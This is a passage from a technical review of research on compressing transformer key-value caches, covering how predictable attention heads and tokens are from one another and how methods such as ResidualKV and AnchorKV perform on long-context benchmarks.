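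The relation also differs between heads. When all heads of a layer shared one network, Mistral kept 79.5% of its score. The heads could still store the same information, because each head can encode its values in its own coordinates, and a shared network would have to handle all of these encodings at once.

Part of the relation between keys and values carries over from text to text. The table shows how well Llama performed after different numbers of training steps, with the values compressed fourfold and the keys kept exact. One version started from random parameters, and the other also had the linear map from the weights.

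| Training steps | RULER, network only | RULER, with linear map | LongBench, network only | LongBench, with linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5 | 79.0 | 59.0 | 78.1 |
| 100 | 88.9 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 91.5 |
| 200 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |

The weights give the network an initial advantage of almost 20 points, which disappears after enough training on the text. Training the starting parameters on many other texts helps even more. Llama then kept about 91% on both benchmarks at fourfold compression after only two training steps on the new text, even with compressed keys. After 150 steps, it kept 93.9% on RULER and 99.6% on LongBench.

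These figures suggest that much of the mapping is common to all texts and that the rest matters for LongBench. They don't give the exact split, because even two steps adapt the network to the text. A test with no steps would be more informative, but Delgado and colleagues leave the question open.

### Which tokens are hardest to predict

Delgado and colleagues show that it matters which tokens receive corrections. In one RULER task, the model has to find a particular item hidden in a text of 4,000 tokens. Llama solved 98% of the cases when the worst-predicted tokens received corrections, but fewer than 40% when the same number of randomly chosen tokens did. The researchers don't identify the tokens with the largest errors, and they list as an open question whether the same kinds of token are hard to predict in every text.

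A plausible reason is that the hidden item is unlike the surrounding text. A network trained on the whole text would fit the common patterns first and predict the odd item poorly, so ranking by error would select exactly the tokens the question is about. Random selection would miss most of them. If so, the task suits ranking by error unusually well, and the method might miss an important fact in more ordinary wording.

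The tokens whose values are hardest to predict are generally not the most important ones. On Llama, Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between the errors of their fixed maps and scores for token importance. Rebuilding the values with the smallest errors gave better results than rebuilding those of the least important tokens, by 2.31 points on average.

### Why a smaller error need not mean better performance

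The weak relation that Delgado and colleagues found between reconstruction error and LongBench performance rests on only about eight source-target pairs. $R^2$ would remove the difference in scale between keys and values, because it divides by the target's variance. But for a given target in a given layer, $R^2$ and squared error always rank the sources in the same order, so when the source with the smaller error preserves less performance, $R^2$ will also wrongly rank it higher.

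For values, we can see how this happens from the formula for attention. If the keys are exact, the error in a head's output for token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(v_j - \hat v_j).$$

If a head puts 90% of its weight on one token out of a hundred, the error in its output depends almost entirely on how well the probe predicts that token's value, even though that value counts no more toward $R^2$ than any of the other 99. Even a large error in the output may be harmless if later layers don't use the direction it lies in.

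Errors in attention outputs should therefore be a better guide than errors in the cached vectors. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this idea in a compression method called *GRKV*. After deleting tokens from the cache, GRKV adjusts the remaining keys and values to change the attention outputs as little as possible. Of the methods they compared for merging deleted tokens into the remaining ones, it was the only one that improved overall performance on LongBench and RULER. But reducing the error in attention outputs doesn't always improve accuracy. In the retrieval task above, Delgado and colleagues also reserved some of the corrections for the first eight tokens, which often receive a lot of attention. This reduced the output error but didn't improve accuracy.

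*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) measures the probability that a model with a compressed cache assigns to the answers it gave with the full cache. This measure was useful for comparing similar methods, but not methods with different aims. For example, replacing a text with a summary scored poorly on this measure, but the model still answered questions well.

The harm from an error also depends on whether it affects keys or values, but the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that rebuilding values helped consistently, while rebuilding keys sometimes made results worse than rebuilding nothing. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), predicting half of the values from other heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.30 points, while predicting half of the keys lowered it by 1.97. The two results are compatible if other heads predict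 keys much more accurately than values, because a small error in a key can do less damage than a large error in a value.

$R^2$ measures shared variance. Calling a vector redundant makes the stronger claim that the model could do without it, which can be tested by running the model on the predictions alone. When Delgado and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B by leaving out the corrections, its LongBench score fell from 99.0% to 64.9% of the original, even though they had fitted every network to the text in question.

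## Predicting one head from other heads, and how this arises in training

A head's own keys are one possible source for predicting what it stores. Other heads are another, because those in the same layer read the same hidden state and those in earlier layers read a similar one. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* examines how well the keys, values or queries of one head predict those of another, and how this changes during training. The chance level for a single source head is far below that for a whole layer, so a high $R^2$ from one head is harder to attribute to chance.

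### Probes between single heads

The researchers ran 150 passages from C4, a collection of web text, through Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B, or about 30,000 tokens per model. They fitted a least-squares regression from each head's vectors (the source) to those of every other head in the same layer or a later one (the target). For each target, they then took the highest-scoring sources and fitted a new regression on all of them together.

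For the keys of Llama-3.1-8B, the median $R^2$ between two heads was 0.57. The mean was 0.71 with the three best source heads and 0.76 with the five best, and with five, more than three quarters of the heads scored above 0.72. The chance level is 0.03 for one source head and 0.16 for five. Overfitting can't explain much of the gap, because a regression on 640 unrelated coordinates and 30,000 independent examples reaches an $R^2$ of only about 0.02 on the text used to fit it.

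The figure for pairs is less certain than the one for five heads. The paper gives a median of 0.57 in one place, with 75% of pairs above 0.5, and a median of about 0.50 in another, with roughly half above 0.5. A breakdown by distance between layers, possibly for a different model, has averages of only 0.25 to 0.29. All of these are still many times the chance level.

$R^2$ depends only slightly on how many layers separate the heads. It averaged 0.29 for heads up to two layers apart and 0.26 for heads three or more layers apart. If heads predicted each other mainly through what the last few layers had added to the residual stream, $R^2$ should fall quickly with distance. The slow decline fits better with a few high-variance directions that persist through the model and influence heads at every depth.

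How well one head can be predicted from others also depends on the text. On GSM8K, the median $R^2$ for Llama's keys with five source heads was about 0.85, higher than on web text. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the hidden states, which probably vary in fewer directions when every passage is a school arithmetic problem. *KV-CoRE* (2026), a study of how compressible caches are, also found that the effective rank of keys and values depends on the kind of text.

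### Before and during training

In a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B, the average $R^2$ between two key heads was below 0.05, and fewer than 5% of pairs exceeded 0.10. This is close to chance, as we would expect if the untrained model's hidden states are evenly spread. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) measured the spread of hidden states in an untrained 28-layer model and found it nearly even. When that model was trained, on time series instead of text, the effective rank of its hidden states quickly collapsed in almost every layer.

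Researchers can follow how predictability changes during training in OLMo-2 because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. At the start of training, nearly every head in OLMo-2-7B had its best predictor in a different layer. After 50,000 to 100,000 steps, most heads had their best predictor in their own layer, and this remained true until training ended.

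Chance is enough to explain the starting point. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so most of the permitted sources for a typical head are in earlier layers. If each source were equally likely to be the best, only about 13% of heads would have their best predictor in their own layer. Later in training, a majority do, which is far more than chance would produce.

The share of links within layers may rise during training because the key matrices within a layer become more alike, or because the layers' inputs become more different. An untrained layer may change the hidden state so little that a head several layers away is as good a predictor as one in the same layer. Once the layers make larger changes, heads in the same layer predict each other better than distant heads do because they read exactly the same input, even if their matrices are no more alike than before. Because the measurements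 are shares, the share of links between layers must also fall when the share within layers rises, so they don't show that heads in different layers became worse at predicting each other.

### Overlap dimension

To see whether the matrices do become more alike, the researchers measured the overlap dimension of each layer. If $W_{K,i}$ is the key matrix of head $i$ and $W_K$ contains the matrices of all $H$ heads side by side, then

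$$\mathrm{OD} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \operatorname{rank}(W_{K,i}) - \operatorname{rank}(W_K).$$

The first term adds up the number of dimensions each head reads, and the second counts the dimensions the heads cover together. Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates, one head reads the first two, and another reads the last two. Their ranks add up to 4, but together they cover only 3 dimensions, so the overlap dimension is 1.

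After 100 training steps, the keys of different heads in a layer of OLMo-2-7B shared fewer than 5 dimensions, as did the queries and the values. The overlap between keys then grew fastest, almost exponentially. The overlap between queries grew more slowly, and the overlap between values hardly changed. The researchers think this growing overlap probably underlies the growing predictability.

In this model, each layer has 32 key heads with 128 coordinates each, for a total of 4,096, which is also the width of the hidden state. If every head has full rank, the overlap dimension is 4,096 minus the rank of the whole key matrix. This is the number of hidden-state directions that no longer affect the layer's keys. A trained matrix rarely has singular values of exactly zero, so the number depends on the threshold below which researchers treat a singular value as zero.

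Overlap dimension also doesn't determine $R^2$. If two heads have one coordinate each and read directions 10 degrees apart, their overlap dimension is 0, but with an evenly spread hidden state the $R^2$ between them is 0.97. If a layer loses a direction in which the hidden state never varies, its overlap dimension may rise, but no head becomes easier to predict, because that direction never contributed to the keys. So a flat overlap-dimension curve for values doesn't prove that their matrices stay unrelated, and a rising curve for keys doesn't by itself explain why $R^2$ goes up.

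Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, use a graded measure that does register near-alignment. For heads $i$ and $j$ with $k$ coordinates each, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert P_i P_j\rVert_F^2,$$

where $P_i$ is the projection onto the space that head $i$ reads. The measure is 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical and $k/d$ on average if they are random. For an evenly spread hidden state and a target head that gives equal weight to all its directions, it equals the $R^2$ of a probe from one head to the other.

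Xiao and colleagues applied the overlap measure to query matrices. The average overlap within a layer was 0.188 in GPT-2, where chance is 0.083, and 0.100 in Llama-3.2-1B, where chance is 0.031. Every layer of both models was above chance, while a randomly initialised GPT-2 was exactly at chance. Training therefore aligns heads, but an overlap of 0.1 is far below an $R^2$ of 0.5. Keys may align more than queries, as they do in OLMo-2, and the measure weights all directions within a head equally, although some matter more than others. Even so, the result suggests that aligned weights make heads highly predictable from one another only when the hidden states are also uneven.

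### What the theorem about random weights proves

The researchers also prove that two heads with random weights predict each other badly. Let $A$ and $B$ be the key matrices of two heads, each with $m$ rows, one for each coordinate of the hidden state, and $k \le m/2$ columns. All entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden state $x$ is also Gaussian and varies equally in every direction. Then, for some constant $c > 0$,

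$$\Pr\Big\{\min_C\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert xAC - xB\rVert^2 < \tfrac{1}{2}k(m-k)\Big\} \le 2e^{-cm}.$$

Here $C$ is the linear map from the first head's keys to the second's. For a wide hidden state, even the best map therefore almost certainly has an error of at least $\tfrac12 k(m-k)$.

The proof starts by averaging over the hidden state $x$. Because $x$ has the same variance in all directions, the expected error is $\lVert AC-B\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $AC-B$. The best $C$ reproduces the part of $B$ that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $A$, which leaves the part of each column of $B$ in the other $m-k$ dimensions. Since the columns of $B$ are random and independent of $A$, this part has an expected squared length of $m-k$. By the Hanson–Wright inequality, its squared length is very unlikely to be less than half of that. Adding up the $k$ columns gives the bound.

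The paper then states the bound as $\tfrac12 mk$, which doesn't follow, because $m-k$ is smaller than $m$. With $k \le m/2$, the argument guarantees only $\tfrac14 mk$. The error makes little difference for the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, where $m-k$ is 3,968 and $m$ is 4,096.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't rule out untrained heads predicting each other almost as well as trained ones do. The target's total variance is about $mk$, so the error of $\tfrac12 k(m-k)$ that the theorem allows corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.52. The expected error, $k(m-k)$, is more informative because it gives an $R^2$ of $k/m$, which is again the chance level.

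The theorem also assumes that the hidden state's variance is spread evenly across directions. If $x$ has covariance $\Sigma$, the error becomes $\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}(AC-B)\rVert_F^2$, and directions with little variance contribute little to it. Two random heads can then predict each other well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.72 in the earlier example where one direction held 71% of the variance. Trained models have uneven hidden states, so the theorem can't show that their heads are predictable because their weights are aligned.

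### Learned and architectural at once

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* concludes that predictability is learned rather than architectural. Shutova and colleagues attributed it to keys and values sharing their input. These explanations are compatible, because two heads with statistically independent inputs could not predict each other, whatever the model had learned. The shared residual stream makes prediction possible, and training determines how far its accuracy rises above chance.

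The architecture accounts for more of the score when the source includes more heads. With a single source head, the chance level is so low that nearly all of the measured score requires training. But if the key matrix is invertible, a whole layer's keys can predict its values perfectly even in an untrained model.

We can't tell which learned change makes heads predictable by comparing a trained model with an untrained one, because both the weights and the hidden states differ. The baseline described earlier, which applies random matrices to a trained model's hidden states, would show how much predictability uneven hidden states produce by themselves. Giving trained key matrices evenly spread inputs would show how much aligned weights produce by themselves. Both tests need only a published model and a sample of text.

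### Shared gradients

The researchers leave the cause open but suggest that heads become aligned because they learn from the same inputs. During training, the gradient for a head's key matrix is

$$\nabla W_{K,i} = \sum_t h_t^\top g_{t,i},$$

where $h_t$ is the normalised hidden state of token $t$, written as a row, and $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient with respect to the head's key for that token. Each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of hidden states, and all heads in the layer use the same hidden states. If these lie mostly along a few directions, so will the updates to every head.

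Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found evidence for the first part of this argument. At several points in the training of different language models, they used the models' activations to identify a small set of directions, then compared these with the actual gradients. The gradients were unusually large along these directions, which also accounted for more of the gradients' unevenness than control sets of the same size. The study didn't examine whether the heads in a layer became aligned as a result.

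Gradients may also make heads differ from one another. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared individual heads in Pythia-1.4B with the leading term of the gradient, calculated from the statistics of a text collection. Heads in different layers came to resemble this term at different times, and heads in the middle layer soon varied widely in how closely they matched it.

However, shared inputs can't explain why keys overlap more than values, because the gradients for key and value matrices have the same form and contain the same hidden states. Only $g_{t,i}$ differs, so the explanation must involve how the model uses keys and values.

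One way to test the idea is to compare optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The common optimizer Adam scales the step for each weight separately. A newer one, Muon, adjusts each matrix update to have nearly the same size in all directions, which prevents a few strong gradient directions from dominating. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with each optimizer, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. The query, key and value matrices had a notably higher stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) in the Muon model than in the Adam model.

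*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) likewise found that Muon spreads query and key weights more evenly than Adam does. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), this is because Adam-style updates have to build up a matrix from many low-rank steps, whereas Muon can update all directions in one.

If dominant gradient directions make heads predictable, heads trained with Muon should have a lower $R^2$. But a lower $R^2$ wouldn't be enough to confirm this explanation, because Muon also changes the hidden states. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), the average effective rank of GPT-2's hidden states was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. A fair comparison of the Muon and Adam weights would have to use the same hidden-state covariance for both.

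### Weight decay

Most training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. It could align heads in several ways. In the simplest, it shrinks the weights along directions that the hidden states don't use. Gradients have no component along these directions, so nothing counteracts the decay, and all heads in the layer lose the same directions. Xiao and colleagues prove that such weights shrink exponentially in a linear classifier with fixed inputs. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) makes a similar argument for attention weights along rarely used directions. Losing these directions would increase the overlap dimension but barely affect $R^2$, because heads can't differ in directions where the hidden state doesn't vary.

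Xiao and colleagues also show that decay can favour identical heads, a result they call a toy-model insight. If the sum of two query matrices is fixed, the penalty on their squared entries is smallest when the matrices are equal. For example, if two single numbers must add up to 2, the penalty is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). However, attention doesn't depend on the sum of its heads' query matrices.

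A third mechanism works within each head. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that applying weight decay to the two matrices amounts to penalising the sum of their product's singular values, which tends to drive the small ones to zero. The same applies to the product of the value and output matrices.

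*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the effect is in practice. They trained versions of OLMo-2-1B on 30 billion tokens with 11 strengths of weight decay from 0 to 1. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. At the usual strength of 0.1, the attention products had nearly full rank, as did those of the published model. A strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, while the value-output product stayed close to full rank.

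Weight decay thus affects keys more than values, which matches the difference in overlap. But at the usual strength, its effect on rank seems too small to explain the strong predictability of ordinary models. Low rank within a head also doesn't imply overlap between heads, because two heads could each lose half of their directions and still have none in common. Han and colleagues' models differ only in weight decay, so measuring the $R^2$ between their heads would directly test whether weight decay makes heads more predictable from one another.

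### Uneven hidden states

Training could also make heads predictable without aligning them, by concentrating the hidden state in fewer directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the effective rank of the hidden states changes in three phases. It collapses while the learning rate is rising at the start of training, then grows two- to threefold, and later falls again. The pattern appears across the layers of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. In simple models that they could analyse mathematically, the researchers traced this pattern to uneven word frequencies and a hidden state much smaller than the vocabulary.

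The overlap dimension of OLMo-2's keys, by contrast, only rises. If predictability within layers also rises steadily, uneven hidden states can't be its only cause, since the states become more even during part of training. But this comparison is rough because effective rank predicts $R^2$ poorly. Repeating the random-matrix test on the hidden states of each checkpoint would be more reliable.

As in Salfati's experiments on GPT-2, the directions with the most variance aren't the ones that matter most. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the final hidden states of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

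As we saw for neighbouring layers, uneven hidden states can't explain why keys are more predictable than values. *SD-Cache* (2026) reports that, for a document of 768 tokens, 43 directions typically held 90% of the variance in the 128 key coordinates of a single Qwen3-4B head. Values needed 77 directions, and evenly spread random vectors needed 103. The key matrices, or the normalisation that Qwen3 applies to its keys, must therefore concentrate variance more than the value matrices do. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) similarly reports that earlier studies consistently describe keys as concentrated but disagree about values.

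*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared what the value and output matrices of different heads read from the hidden state. Its baseline, random matrices weighted by the same data, allows for uneven hidden states. The paper found weak signs that heads in the same layer read from distinct spaces, which agrees with the flat overlap of values in OLMo-2.

These causes can reinforce one another. Weights along dominant directions in the hidden state receive larger gradients, weight decay removes weights along the other directions, and the resulting heads help shape the hidden states that later layers take as input. Developers can also change the outcome deliberately through their choice of training method. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026) presents a procedure that made the caches of Qwen2.5 models easier to compress, though the procedure didn't specifically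 target linear relations between heads.

### Rebuilding half of the heads

The compression method in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* keeps half of the key and value heads in full and rebuilds each of the others from at most five stored heads. Unlike AQUA-KV, it stores no remainder. To choose the heads, the software searches for the highest $R^2$ threshold at which half of the heads still have enough good predictors among the rest.

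The average score on five benchmarks fell from 58.50 to 54.04 for Falcon3-10B, from 63.61 to 58.08 for Qwen3-32B and from 55.72 to 45.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. These losses of 4.5 to 9.9 points are larger than they look, because the benchmarks are largely multiple-choice and guessing earns part of the score. On Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, Llama dropped from 73.87% to 61.40%, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. A few scores hardly changed, and Qwen's result on TruthfulQA rose by about a point.

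The losses mentioned earlier, 1.97 points for rebuilt keys and 4.30 for rebuilt values, come from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They are averages over six mathematics tests, although one of the paper's tables labels them as GSM8K. Rebuilding half of the keys and half of the values lowered the average by 6.73 points. On GSM8K alone, the baseline was 75.35, and the losses were 0.75 points for keys, 2.57 for values and 4.32 for both.

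### Maps fitted on one kind of text and used on another

The researchers also fitted the linear maps separately on text from GSM8K, the programming benchmark HumanEval and psychology questions, and tested each set of maps on all three areas. The table shows the results for Llama. "Other subjects" is the average for computer science, law, health and psychology questions.

| Test | Half of the heads rebuilt | Full cache | Maths maps | Coding maps | Psychology maps |
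|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Keys | 36.77 | 34.80 | 34.86 | 33.79 |
| Mathematics | Values | 36.77 | 32.47 | 30.46 | 31.53 |
| Mathematics | Both | 36.77 | 30.04 | 27.98 | 27.18 |
| Coding | Keys | 58.35 | 51.82 | 45.73 | 46.34 |
| Coding | Values | 58.35 | 42.68 | 49.39 | 35.36 |
| Coding | Both | 58.35 | 20.12 | 39.63 | 12.80 |
| Other subjects | Keys | 41.68 | 40.60 | 40.52 | 40.00 |
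| Other subjects | Values | 41.68 | 37.25 | 35.91 | 41.16 |
| Other subjects | Both | 41.68 | 36.27 | 36.09 | 41.44 |

For keys, the source of the maps made little difference outside coding. On the coding test, HumanEval, the maths maps beat the coding maps by only ten of 164 problems. The source mattered more for values. The coding score fell to 35.36 with psychology maps but stayed at 49.39 with coding maps. The coding maps may have had an unfair advantage, since they were fitted on text from the same benchmark as the test. But psychology maps also did best on the other subjects, including law and health.

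The formula for the best linear map explains why only some maps still work on different text. If one head's key is $a+b$ and another's is $2(a+b)$, the best map multiplies the first key by 2 on any text. If the second key is $a-b$, the best map depends on how $a$ and $b$ vary. With variances of 9 and 1, as in the earlier example, the best multiplier is 0.8. On text where the variances are 1 and 9, the best multiplier is −0.8, and multiplying by 0.8 gives an $R^2$ of −1.9.

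A map that works on all text therefore suggests that the matrices read the same directions, while one that works only on similar text suggests a correlation in the hidden states. Keys transfer better than values, which is consistent with the key matrices increasingly overlapping while the value matrices do not. Benchmark scores test this only indirectly, because they also depend on how sensitive the model is to errors. Measuring the $R^2$ of each map on the unfamiliar text would test it directly.

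## Predicting a token's keys and values from other tokens

In the survey by Shutova and colleagues, linear maps from the one to three preceding tokens explained little of a token's keys and values. Yet two compression methods from 2026 rebuild most of the cache from other tokens, many of them far back in the text. Both results can hold because the linear maps must predict a token's vectors from the preceding tokens alone, while a compression method already has the vector and can search for a similar earlier one.

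### Why the preceding token is a poor source

Thousands of different words can follow "the", including "river" and "verdict". A probe that predicts a token's keys and values from those of the preceding token receives similar input in all these cases, so it can do little better than output the average of the vectors that tend to follow. A more flexible probe would have the same limit. Even a language model that uses the whole preceding text often has a perplexity of 10 to 20, and the likely next tokens can have very different keys and values.

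A linear map also misses much of the regularity that does exist. "York" often follows "New", and "course" often follows "of", but one matrix has to fit every such pair. With 1,024 input coordinates, a linear map can fit arbitrary outputs for at most 1,024 linearly independent inputs, but Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

Suppose "Paris" occurs at positions 40 and 900. A probe has to predict the key and value at position 900 from the word at position 899, which may be "in". Software that searches the cache has already computed the key and value at position 900, so it can find that they resemble those at position 40 and store a reference to that position. Choosing one of 1,000 earlier tokens takes 10 bits, far less than the 2,048 numbers that a layer of Llama-3.1-8B stores for each token. But those bits contain information about the target that the probe doesn't have, so the accuracy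 of a search isn't comparable with the $R^2$ of a probe.

A search also finds some similarity by chance. If vectors were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the target. Real keys and values vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance similarity is higher.

### ResidualKV: the average of four similar tokens

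*ResidualKV* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) joined each token's keys (before the rotary encoding) and values in Qwen2.5-7B into one vector and searched all earlier tokens for the closest match. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and 59.7% of them were more than 16 positions away. The other 40% were among the 16 preceding tokens, so in a long text a nearby token is still much more likely than any particular distant one to be the best match.

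If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.92, their difference is 40% as long as either vector, and its squared length is 16% of either vector's. Subtracting a vector's best match would therefore remove about 84% of its squared length. Hao and colleagues report that subtracting references makes the vectors much shorter, but they show this only in a histogram.

The share of variance removed may be much smaller, because Qwen2.5's constant key bias makes even unrelated keys similar. If this constant part made up half of the keys' squared length, a remainder with 16% of the squared length would give an $R^2$ of 0.68. If it made up 80%, the $R^2$ would be 0.2. Comparing the 0.92 with the average similarity between keys of randomly chosen tokens would show how much of it comes from matching content.

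The compression method keeps every tenth token as a reference. For each of the other tokens, it finds the four references at the smallest Euclidean distance and averages them. Averaging helps because every reference also has features of its own. Suppose a vector is the sum of a part that depends on the kind of content, with variance $S$, and an independent part specific to the token, with variance $N$. If the software subtracts the average of $k$ references with the same kind of content, the remainder has variance $(1+1/k)N$, so

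$$R^2 = \frac{S - N/k}{S+N}.$$

With $S = 3$ and $N = 1$, one reference gives an $R^2$ of 0.5 and four give 0.69. Adding more references cannot raise $R^2$ above 0.75, and in practice it eventually brings in worse matches.

The software still has to store what the references miss. A small neural network turns the token's vector and the averaged reference into shorter codes, and the software stores the difference between the two codes, usually at 4 bits per number. For Llama-3.1-8B, each code has 512 numbers instead of 2,048. A linear map later converts the stored difference into a correction to the averaged reference. Hao and colleagues trained the network and the linear map on 160 million tokens of web text for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter text models, keeping the language models frozen. A few layers don't use references and store their whole cache at 4 bits per number.

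The next table shows average scores at different storage levels. In most rows, the model also attends to only some of the past tokens, which is a separate source of error.

| Model and test | Cache size | Tokens attended to | Full cache | ResidualKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 16% | 100% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 13% | 30% | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 17.5% | 40% | 50.5 | 50.1 |
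| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, images and video | 8% | 10% | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images and video | 10% | 10% | 74.5 | 74.4 |

Tasks that require looking up exact strings seem harder. With its cache compressed to 16% of full size and attention limited to a fifth of the tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 34.6 on one such task and 0.0 on another. Hao and colleagues give no full-cache scores for these tasks, so the loss from compression is unknown.

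The method needs few references. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, Hao and colleagues let the gaps between references widen as the text went on. At the most extreme setting, the LongBench score was 47.1, compared with 47.4 when every tenth token was a reference. At that setting, their formula gives a 10,000-token text about 48 references, spaced about 1,000 tokens apart near the end. So few references can't include an earlier occurrence of most names or phrases. They must mainly supply something common to many tokens, while the stored codes supply the details.

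Removing the references lowered Llama's LongBench score from 50.3 to 45.9 at a similar cache size, but part of that drop may come from losing a constant offset. The linear map that rebuilds the vectors has no constant term, so without references the codes also have to represent any offset. Testing a version that subtracts only the average vector, like the control Shutova and colleagues ran for AQUA-KV, would show how much the search itself contributes.

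### AnchorKV: a scaled copy for every token

Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*, go further and store no correction at all for many tokens. (Their method is unrelated to the one of the same name by Li and colleagues.) Each head keeps the exact keys and values of one token in 128, the anchors. For every other key or value $x$, the software finds the anchor $a$ whose direction is closest and stores the anchor's number and one coefficient:

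$$\gamma = \frac{x \cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad \hat{x} = \gamma a.$$

If a key is $(3, 1)$ and its anchor is $(2, 0)$, the coefficient $\gamma$ is 1.5, the approximation is $(3, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 1)$. For a head with 128 coordinates, storing the anchor's index and $\gamma$ takes 4 bytes, while storing the full vector takes 256.

The software uses the rest of its memory budget to store remainders at 2 bits per number. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of keys and values that receive a correction comes from applying the paper's memory formula to a text of about 32,000 tokens, the length of the RULER texts here.

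| Compression | Keys and values with a correction | RULER average | RULER retrieval among distractors | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3 | 99 | 50.0 |
| 5× | all | 87.3 | 96 | 49.1 |
| 10× | 52% | 86.8 | 90 | 48.7 |
| 15× | 29% | 85.9 | 80 | 47.7 |
| 20× | 17% | 82.6 | 59 | 47.1 |

At 20 times compression, about five sixths of the keys and values are scaled copies of another token's, and the model keeps 94% of its score on both benchmarks. Llama-3.1-70B keeps 99% of its score on RULER. The average includes a large loss on the task where the model has to pick out one item among many similar ones. Similar items probably share an anchor, so the features that distinguish them would be in the remainder, which the software mostly discards.

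When Khalaf and colleagues left out the corrective remainders and used the whole memory budget for anchors, accuracy fell at every compression level they tested, so the tokens are similar but not interchangeable.

Keys are also much less similar after the rotary encoding, which is the form attention uses. The encoding rotates the keys of two occurrences of a word by different angles, and this lowered the median cosine similarity between a key and its nearest anchor by 0.27. A drop from 0.90 to 0.63, for example, would increase the remainder from 44% of the key's length to 78%. Both methods therefore compare keys before the rotation.

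### Three meanings of "redundant"

Researchers may call a token redundant because its vectors resemble those of other tokens, because it can be predicted from the surrounding text, or because it receives little attention. These properties often occur together, but none implies the others. The tenth mention of a character in a story may have vectors similar to those of earlier mentions and still receive a lot of attention. The word "of" in "the United States of America" is easy to predict even where its vectors don't closely match those of any other token. A password in the middle of a long document is impossible to predict, but it may receive no attention until someone asks for it.

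AnchorKV's rule for choosing corrections treats similarity and attention as separate factors. For a value with remainder $r_t$ and attention weight $\alpha_t$, the estimated benefit of a correction is

$$\alpha_t^2\, \lVert r_t\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the queries of the last 32 tokens. A value with a weight of 0.1 and a remainder of length 2 scores 0.04, while one with a weight of 0.4 and a remainder of length 0.2 scores only 0.0064. The rule for keys is similar but also allows for how a changed attention weight would alter the output. At every compression level, these rules gave better results than ranking by similarity to the anchor, by the size of the remainder or by attention alone. The differences were largest at 20 times compression, where random choice did far worse than any of the others.

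The same paper shows the risk of deleting tokens that have received little attention. In one RULER task, the model must retrieve a single fact hidden in the text. Llama-3.1-8B scores 100 on this task with a full cache. With 20 times compression, it scores 2 under AdaKV, which keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most. It scores 90 under AnchorKV, because even a roughly approximated token remains available to later queries.

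Conversely, repeated content can attract attention. In *RoCoKV*, Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues (2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning, full of loops and repeated checks. They point out that repeated tokens may receive high attention scores because they are close in position or meaning to important ones. Their method limits the model to a small selection of past tokens at each step. It ranks tokens by approximate attention, but lowers the score of any token whose key resembles the average of the last eight keys. It also selects more tokens when the model is uncertain about its next word.

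With about 128 tokens selected, the similarity penalty alone was of little use on hard problems. Two reasoning models solved none of the problems from AIME25, a mathematics competition, and 4.6% and 9.2% of those in MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. With adaptive selection added, they solved 14.6% and 18.8% of AIME25 and 64.6% and 80.0% of MATH500. This suggests that repetition wasn't the main reason the models attended to the wrong tokens. However, the penalty lowers a score by at most 10% at the default setting, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a stronger one.

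### Deleting tokens that later text makes easy to guess

Gould and van den Hengel (2026), in *Back from the Future*, delete tokens that a model could guess from what follows them. They define the counter-causal surprise of token $x_i$ as

$$s_i = 1 - P(x_i \mid x_{i+1}, \dots, x_t)$$

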